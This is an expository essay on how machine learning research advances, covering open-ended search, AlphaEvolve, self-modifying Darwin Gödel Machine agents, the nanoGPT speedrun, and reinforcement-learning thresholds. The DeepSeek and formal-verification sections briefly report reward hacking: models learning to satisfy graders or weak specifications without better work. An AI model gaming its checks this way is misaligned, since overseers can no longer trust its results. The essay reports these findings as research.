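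Stanley started from another user's picture of an alien face and tried to breed more alien faces. The eyes moved down until the picture began to look like a car, so he bred cars instead. Someone who wanted a car from the start would have had no reason to choose the alien face.

This example illustrates a stepping stone well, but it is weak evidence about research. Stanley could change his goal whenever something interesting appeared, whereas a company that needs cheaper training can't accept an unrelated discovery instead. The published images also don't show how many branches produced nothing interesting.

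### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of open-endedness. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error when the observer has seen everything up to time t and predicts what will appear at time T. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

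- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

So an observer who stops learning will find the designs harder and harder to predict, while one who keeps watching will predict them better. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next.

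A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended too, since it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. AlphaGo trained towards one fixed objective, winning, so a system can meet this definition while still pursuing an objective, unlike novelty search. The definition also doesn't require usefulness. A stream of training methods could be novel to researchers and learnable by them without making any model cheaper to train.

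### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs while pursuing a goal that the user has set. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
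2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model proposes edits to the parent, usually as blocks of replacement code.
4. The system runs the edited program, scores it, and adds it to the database if it looks promising.

A fast Gemini model supplies most of the suggestions, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones. New programs go through easy tests first, so bad ones use little compute, while a promising one may get 100 hours of it.

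Parents come from "the better-performing programs" (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), but the database also preserves variety. Its design draws on two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into kinds and keeps the best of each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as traits for measuring variety, so a long program could survive even if a short one scored higher. The other method divides the population into islands that evolve largely separately, so one early success doesn't take over the whole population.

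AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which dated from 1969, needed 49. The search made 15 successive changes to the starting program. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. This took engineers days instead of months. A new rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

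The last two results let existing chips do more work, so they add to the available compute and leave A unchanged. They are also small. If A rises tenfold a year, it gains 1% about every day and a half.

Novikov and colleagues tested the system by removing one component at a time. Performance on matrix multiplication fell when

- the model always started from the original program,
- the prompt contained no background on the problem,
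- the system could not improve its own prompts,
- it could change only one part of the program, or
- it used only a small language model.

The first of these tests shows that building on earlier results helps. It doesn't show that keeping inferior programs helps, because a search that always modified the best program so far would also build on earlier results. But scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure that mattered, which hints that keeping inferior programs does help, perhaps because programs that were good in other ways gave the language model useful ideas.

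People still choose much of the direction of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months adjusting the goals and constraints they gave AlphaEvolve before it produced valid solutions. The search method is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that also uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

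### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code, but the language model never changes.

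The system archives every new agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents. It is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen. If that chance were proportional to score divided by number of offspring, an agent that scores 40% and has four offspring would be half as likely to be the next parent as one that scores 20% and has one.

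After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On a subset of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions.

| Version | Which agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive, with better ones favoured | 50.0% | 38.0% |
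| Greedy | Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest that still works | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement | Any in the archive, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The gap between 50% and 23% overstates the value of stepping stones, because the system can't undo a bad change without an archive. Greedy search can go back to the best version so far, and that accounts for 17 of the 27 points. The other 10 come from also building on agents that weren't the best. Two of the winning agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, and a greedy search would have abandoned both.

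Ten points is a substantial gain, but the evidence for it is thin. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 of 50 tasks and greedy search solved 15. Three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in those runs probably doesn't explain the lead, though greedy search may vary more. Noisy scores are a known problem in this kind of work. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that, because of noise, every automated method it tested chose agent designs that did worse than a simple majority vote.

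Some of the improvements carried over to other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score by only about one point.

### Successors that change how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change, and designed it for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. They tested it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot.

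The median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 on the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot. Without an archive, the medians reached 0 on the papers and 0.12 on the robot. The result on the papers is less dramatic than it looks, because the original agent scored 0 only for giving answers in the wrong format, and the 95% interval without an archive extends to 0.56. The baseline without an archive was also a weak one, since each new agent replaced the last even if it was worse.

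The hyperagents' improved procedures, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, also helped them build better agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. This is closer to a feedback loop than better coding tools are. But the language model was frozen, people had set the tasks in advance, and the paper does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

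Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the search chooses which agents to build on. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good choice if its descendants do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate that value, since most of the descendants don't exist yet.

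### Whether machine learning research works this way

Histories that trace a successful method back to its stepping stones leave out the odd results that led nowhere, so researchers can't use these histories to decide how many odd results to keep. Experiments like the greedy comparison avoid this problem because the rule for choosing parents is fixed before anyone knows which agents will matter. However, these experiments cover only 80 rounds of changes to one program, which is much narrower in scope than a research field.

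Cost is a more practical objection. Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations to solve the hard maze. If each evaluation were a $1,000 training run, the search would cost $35 million. Lehman and Stanley reply that most tasks allow only a limited number of distinct behaviours, and that starting with simple networks means trying simple behaviours first. But in machine learning there are countless ways to make a model behave differently without making it better, which is more like the maze with its walls removed. Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models, which have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, to discard dull variations before anyone pays to test them.

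Training models to minimize a measured loss has worked very well for a decade. Hughes and colleagues themselves attribute recent progress mainly to training on internet-scale data. They expect good data to run short and doubt that larger fixed datasets will produce open-ended discovery, but this is a forecast. A better argument for open-ended search is that minimizing the loss sets a model's parameters, but someone still has to think of the architecture. Even so, researchers usually decide whether to keep a new architecture by its loss or a similar score.

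Lehman and Stanley can accept all this, since the objective also worked in the medium maze. Loss may be a good guide to the next small improvement but a poor guide to a very different kind of system. But they define a deceptive problem as one on which reasonable searches fail. Unless someone can say in advance which machine learning problems are deceptive, any problem where minimizing loss works will count as an easy case, and any problem where it fails will count as support for their view.

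Existing systems don't settle this question, because people chose the problems those systems work on and the scores used to judge them. The online essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that recent self-improving systems have shown they can optimize a given objective, but not that they can find a new one.

### Which ideas to keep

Recombinant growth concerns how many combinations of ideas exist and how many of them people can test. Lehman and Stanley ask which results to keep as material for the next combination. Weitzman's model drops seed ideas that fail, and Kortum's keeps only the best idea so far, so neither would retain an idea that is poor by today's standard but valuable later.

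The greedy comparison separates the two questions fairly well. Both versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, could make any change to its code, and ran for 80 rounds. They differed only in which agents they built on. As long as a mediocre agent stays in the archive, its part of the adjacent possible can still be reached in one step.

There is also evidence on the other side. On problems of improving mathematical bounds, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that the space of programs to search mattered more than the search method. Simple and complex methods did about equally well when they searched the same space, and widening that space helped all of them.

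A laboratory's choice of which ideas to keep should matter most when experiment compute is scarce, because it then can't rebuild every discarded idea that later becomes useful. But when compute is scarce, every test spent on a weak idea also leaves one fewer for the best idea. In the equation for idea production, a better rule for keeping ideas might raise c, which would speed up research at every level of A. It would lower β only if its advantage grew as A rose. The Darwin Gödel Machine's eighty rounds are too few to distinguish these two effects, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would keep improving if it ran for longer.

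## What the history of machine learning methods shows

The Transformer is probably the best-known recombination in machine learning. When researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, four of its main ingredients were already in use, all less than three years old.

Attention came from machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a translation program that gave more weight to the source words that mattered most for the next word of the translation. Residual connections came from image recognition, where Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that very deep networks train much better when each block of layers adds its input to its output. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton proposed layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer. They developed it largely for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time.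 The last ingredient was Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters that gives each one its own step size, which Diederik Kingma and Ba had published in 2014.

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues combined these ingredients but removed the recurrent network, to which Bahdanau's program had added attention. Without it, their Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Jones's recipes, which can leave ingredients out, describe this step better than Weitzman's pairs do.

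Some later methods make sense only with attention, which works out which words matter to each other by comparing one set of numbers for each word (queries) with another (keys). Rotary embeddings, from 2021, encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, and QK-norm stops them from growing too large. Other improvements to Transformers, such as the simpler normalisation method RMSNorm, would work in many kinds of network. So the Transformer did enlarge the adjacent possible, but by less than the number of later additions to it would suggest.

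### Combinations reported in AI papers

Sternlicht and Hope (2025) ed the abstracts of AI papers from 2019 to 2024 to look for recombination across the whole field. Their dataset, *CHIMERA*, contains 28,164 cases where a paper's authors present the combination as central to their contribution. About two thirds are blends, which fuse several concepts into a new method. The rest are inspirations, where an idea from one place suggests a solution in another. In one inspiration, researchers programmed robots to explore new terrain by treating its unexplored edges as a flock of sheep and the robots as herding dogs.

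Two annotators with science PhDs labelled 580 abstracts. Sternlicht and Hope trained a language model on part of this set and ran it on the rest of the literature. The model was nearly as good as a person at telling whether an abstract described a recombination, but worse at identifying what had been combined. About 60% of the combinations it reported were right, and it found only 37% of the combinations in the test set. Many of the errors were minor, such as starting a phrase in the wrong place.

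A quarter of the recombinations cross disciplines, including 54% of inspirations but under 10% of blends. AI researchers apparently draw analogies from other disciplines but find most of the components they combine within their own. Computer vision and language processing both count as computer science, so moving residual connections from image recognition to translation would not count as crossing disciplines.

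Like the patent data, these figures make recombination look like a normal way to invent. They are less useful for judging whether combinations are getting better or worse. Researchers seldom publish failed combinations, an abstract doesn't show whether anyone later used the method, and the phrase "inspired by" may only be a way of introducing the method.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used to test agents, gives better evidence of usefulness because every new record has to beat the last one. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) allowed them to change almost anything except the text, and required enough runs to show that the result wasn't luck.

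The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026 contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. By October it was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reports a run of 6.7 seconds.

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from, with help from an AI coding assistant.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
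|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | FlexAttention, a tool for efficiently restricting which words attention compares |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | Skip connections in the pattern of the U-net, an image-processing network |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters |

The three multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31-fold, so most of the progress came from using existing ideas. Among the largest records for which Cunningham and Shetty give savings, FlexAttention cut training time by 30%. A bundle that included QK-norm and ReLU², a variant of a standard function inside the network, cut it by 32%, though the same record also changed the starting values of some parameters. Muon cut it by 21%, which is about half of the total contribution from invented ideas.

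Muon is itself a recombination. A training step changes a table of parameters at once, and Muon adjusts the change so that it is about equally strong in every direction. The exact calculation would be too slow, so Jordan and colleagues used a fast approximation that goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. Bernstein had sent them a draft suggesting it for an older method called Shampoo. They had worked out many of the other details in a similar contest for image classifiers. METR's division between imported and invented ideas therefore depends partly on how far back one looks. Developers have since used Muon in much larger language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

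Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Each cut training time by 0.5% to 1.3%, and together they cut it by less than 4%. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep. But the average record at that stage saved only about 1.3%, and METR notes that the four look much like recent human contributions. One of the systems, Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. It is unclear how closely people directed these systems or how many of their attempts failed.

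AI systems have since done more on a separate track, where contestants try to reach a target in fewer training steps and may change only the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and a few related settings. In May 2026, AI agents made about 10,000 runs and reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). People later lowered the human record to 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between a starting point of 3,290 and the human record.

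### Whether the gains are shrinking

The table groups the main-track records in order, using times from Jordan and colleagues and from Brunborg. Some of the times shifted slightly when the organisers changed the timing rules after record 21.

| Records | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|
| 2–21 | 45 minutes to 2.9 minutes | 13% |
| 22–49 | 181 seconds to 129 | 1.2% |
| 50–77 | 129 seconds to 86 | 1.4% |
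| 78–91 | 86 seconds to 68 | 1.7% |
| 92 | 68 seconds to 40 | 41% |
| Brunborg's run | 40 seconds to 6.7 | 83% |

By early 2025 the contestants had mainly used up methods that other people had already developed, so the drop from 13% to 1.2% is weaker evidence of severe fishing out than it looks. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones up to March 2026. METR estimates that an original change took about eight times as much work per 1% of speedup as an imported one.

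For the next 70 records, the average gain did not shrink. Kortum's model with a Pareto tail predicts a constant percentage gain per record. It also predicts that each record will take more attempts than the last, but METR found that the effort per record stayed about the same. Either new ideas kept becoming available, or contestants got better at choosing what to try. The effort estimate is rough, and the list of records leaves out failed attempts, which took up most of the time of the two leading contributors METR interviewed.

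A pause in records is weak evidence that improvements have run out. The record time in the NanoGPT speedrun stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A commenter on the post had thought the contest was saturated.

The two big jumps at the end should be discounted somewhat. Record 92 bundled at least six changes. If they contributed equally, each would have saved about 8%, which is still far more than usual. Brunborg used the machine's idle ordinary processors to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Counting word sequences is one of the oldest methods in language modelling, yet it produced a larger percentage cut than all the other records since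 January 2025 combined. But the table draws on 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than the model trains on. Part of the gain comes from using more data, and one can reasonably doubt that the result is comparable with earlier records.

### Whether later records depend on earlier ones

Many records clearly build on earlier ones. In the two weeks after Muon appeared, two improvements to it cut training time by 10% and 14%, which together is slightly more than Muon had saved. At least ten later records modify Muon or the code that runs it. Record 62 introduced a learned entry for each pair of adjacent tokens. Later contestants made these entries faster to load and update, and record 92 included a large table for word sequences.

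A choice can also become worth reversing. A language model uses one table of parameters to turn input words into numbers and another to score possible next words, and the two tables can share parameters. Record 8 separated them and cut training time by 10%. Record 51 made them share again and, with some retuning, saved 2.5%. Record 53 let them share for the first two thirds of training and then separated them, as part of a group of changes that saved another 2.4%. In the apple-picking model, an apple is gone once someone has picked it, but here changing the same choice produced gains three times because the rest of the program had changed.

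This kind of dependence supports recombinant growth in one small program, but it's less clear how far the results carry over to larger models. Jordan and colleagues scaled up their October 2024 method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched the original GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark at 40% of the baseline cost, a 2.5-fold saving compared with three- to fourfold on the small model. Andrej Karpathy says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, his own training project, came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

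The contest also measures time rather than algorithmic efficiency, and many records came from making the chips do the same arithmetic faster. METR cites two analyses of the gains since OpenAI first trained GPT-2 in 2019. Both estimate that the arithmetic needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, though one finds a much larger total speedup when it includes faster use of the chips.

### A few methods account for most of the gain

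In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small Transformer. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and none of those tested this way reduced it by as much as a factor of 2.

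The efficiency gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. An improvement therefore helps less when added to a method that already has many others, which could make β positive even if researchers keep finding equally clever ideas.

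The larger gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, so the Transformer's advantage is multiplied by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. Undoing most of the changes made to Transformers since 2017 barely altered the exponent, so those changes save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

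Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, lower than the first version of the paper implied:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better division of compute between model size and training text
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The second largely corrected a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and training text should grow together. None of the models of discovery obviously accounts for this correction, since nobody added an ingredient.

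The total is very uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, though the same two changes would still account for most of it. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

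Small improvements may matter more than these results suggest. The experiments left out data selection and anything after 2023, and they could not include methods that companies have kept secret. Records 22 to 91 of the speedrun each cut training time by only about 1.4% on average, yet together they made training 2.7 times as fast. A large company could have accumulated hundreds of such improvements without publishing any. Compute savings are also an incomplete measure of what some methods contribute. Normalisation, for instance, saves only a modest amount of compute but makes training more stable.

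### Why ideas are not interchangeable

In Weitzman's model, the Transformer and a slightly better activation function each add one idea to the stock. But at the scale of 2023, matching the Transformer would take more than fourteen 1.5-fold improvements, even if their savings multiplied perfectly.

In the models of Kortum and Jones, ideas differ in quality, but each idea's quality is drawn once and never changes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, has grown with every increase in compute, and the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

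Estimates of progress depend on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

This makes it risky to use past growth in A to predict a software feedback loop. Research effort and training compute grew together, so a standard estimate of r counts gains from scale as gains from research. If hardware were held fixed, AI researchers could not count on those gains continuing, and r could be well below its historical estimate. But one discovery as important as the Transformer could raise efficiency more than years of steady improvement, and an average of past gains would not predict when such a discovery would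 come.

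## How stronger models, more compute and better tools make new experiments possible

In OpenAI's early years, Andrej Karpathy helped develop an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project came far too early. An agent that presses keys more or less at random hardly ever earns a reward, he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents starting from a language model.

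Cases like this are the main evidence for the claim that progress in AI opens new research directions. Better models are only one possible cause, because compute and software improved over the same years.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. With language models, developers often use problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programs that have to pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a widely used method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training encourages or discourages each attempt according to its advantage:

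advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one attempt in 16 is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. DeepSeek used 32 problems in each training step, so the table also shows how many of the 32 would have both successes and failures.

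| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one success | Useful problems per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 20 | 56% | 18 |
| 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 32 |
| 19 in 20 | nearly 100% | 18 |

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts gets a useful problem about every 20 steps, while one that succeeds 5% of the time gets them 350 times as often. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a real run on a task so hard that the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps.

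### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek applied this method to a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required format, but gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

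The same approach had failed on smaller models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The approach worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and DeepSeek concluded that it needs a large enough starting model.

But size can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which reached 22.3% on the AIME, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists a Xiaomi model of the same size that reached 56.4% through reinforcement learning from its base model.

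A model's pretraining data probably matters a great deal. DeepSeek says its base model could already produce "plausible solution candidates" because the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the output of earlier AI systems had become material for a new one. Qwen2-Math-7B is a useful check on the influence of those answers, because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and so can't have learned to reason by copying that model.

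The method also needed less compute than its predecessor, which trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. DeepSeek replaced those predictions with the group's average reward. A capable base model, a large budget and a more efficient algorithm all contributed to R1, and we can't tell from its success alone which of them was necessary.

### What moves the threshold

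In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the starting model more systematically. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from about 2% to about 18%. Results were unreliable for copies saved between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, where some runs improved and others that differed only in their random seed did not.

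The gains were weaker on harder problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model four times as large, which takes about four times the compute to pretrain, scored better but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. The gain was much larger when they added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining, which takes only about a fifth more compute.

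Researchers can also get past the threshold without switching models. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never succeeded, even after training with four reinforcement learning methods, three of them designed for problems where rewards are rare. When they added easier graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data, the model learned to solve the hard ones too.

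Other easy graphs did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to look at two and then guess. With branches only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never to backtrack. All three sets of graphs were easier versions of the same task, but only one served as a stepping stone, which illustrates how hard stepping stones are to recognise.

### Data, grades and agents

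A model that gets too few rewards to learn well from reinforcement learning can instead be trained on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same base model reached only 47.0% through reinforcement learning. Training small models on the output of large ones was an established technique, but it could not teach long reasoning until there was a large model that did it well.

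*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with guidance from a teacher model. The teacher gives a little guidance on selected problems that the student model always fails. Once the student sometimes succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. The student's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts improved more consistently with this method than with reinforcement learning alone.

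Strong models can also grade work that has no checkable answer. DeepSeek had one of its models compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order, and trained an automatic grader on 66,000 of the clearer judgements. But a model in training can learn to score well with a grader without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these grades only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

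Researchers also use model graders in their own studies. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used language models to compare pairs of correct and failed derivations and find steps that appeared in only one of them. One of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 50 pairs and confirmed fewer than half of the reported differences. Model graders make such comparisons easier, but they also add errors that people have to find.

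Work on agents also requires a minimum level of ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed a language model that could edit software in order to improve its own code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained models to write programs that a computer can prove correct. In the first experiment, training worked only when the researchers gave partial credit for programs that merely compiled. This also encouraged the model to rely on templates that compiled easily, and some programs passed the final check only because the specification was weak.

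### Methods that pay off only at scale

A small experiment can make a good method look bad. The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new architecture is half as efficient as today's standard one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows at the same rate. It would be 1.2 times as efficient at 10^19 FLOP and 2.9 times as efficient at 10^20. A university group that could do only one run, at 10^18 FLOP, would probably reject it.

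The group could still find out with less compute by training several smaller models. The new architecture would need 11.5 times as much compute at 10^16 FLOP, 4.8 times at 10^17 and twice as much at 10^18, so the trend would be visible well before the two methods needed equal compute. The group would then need more compute to confirm that the trend continues and to use the idea, but not to discover it.

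In reinforcement learning, more compute allows more attempts and longer ones. DeepSeek's main run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the model's performance jumped. Checking answers can also be slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model.

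The largest example is the neural network itself. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each parameter affects the error. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications involved, and deep networks became practical only after researchers started using graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

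### Software that makes ideas cheaper to try

Training a model requires the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand and write code for them, then revise both whenever they changed the architecture. Automatic differentiation software now does this work by recording each arithmetic operation as the model runs, then applying the chain rule from calculus backwards through the record. Computing the whole gradient this way takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. Estimating it by changing one parameter at a time would take more than a billion runs for a model with a billion parameters.

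Automatic differentiation mainly saves researchers' time, since hand-written backpropagation was just as efficient with compute. Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX made automatic differentiation routine, and they also run the same code on different chips. A researcher can now add an unusual layer by writing its forward calculation in a few lines, and start training the same day.

The code may still run too slowly to be useful. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 16,000 tokens produces a table of 256 million scores, and moving that table in and out of a GPU's memory can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention is a kernel (a program written for the GPU) that processes the table in small blocks, so it never has to store the whole table. It made attention much faster, but only for the few variants it supported. Anyone with a different variant had to write another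 kernel, which takes specialist skill, or accept slow experiments.

*Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this obstacle. The user writes a short function that adjusts a score or rules out certain pairs of words, and a compiler inserts it into a hand-tuned template. On variants that FlashAttention-2 already supported, the resulting kernels ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times its speed. Training in one PyTorch library became 2.4 times as fast. Users can also combine variants. Ten compatible modifications allow 1,023 combinations, too many to write a kernel for each by hand. Researchers could already describe such combinations, and FlexAttention made them easy to test. It later produced one of the largest gains in the nanoGPT speedrun.

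Coding agents reduce the cost of writing the code for an experiment. With AlphaEvolve, for example, engineers took days instead of months to speed up a routine used in training Gemini. The saving matters less when the rest of the experiment is expensive. Suppose an engineer's time costs $5,000 and an agent can do the same work for $500. If the training run costs $100, the total falls from $5,100 to $600, and a team can try more than eight times as many ideas on the same budget. If the run costs $50,000, the total falls by only 8%. Agents therefore help most with ideas that researchers can test on small models.

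### The hardware lottery

Tools can also narrow research. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Software contributed to the long neglect of neural networks, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

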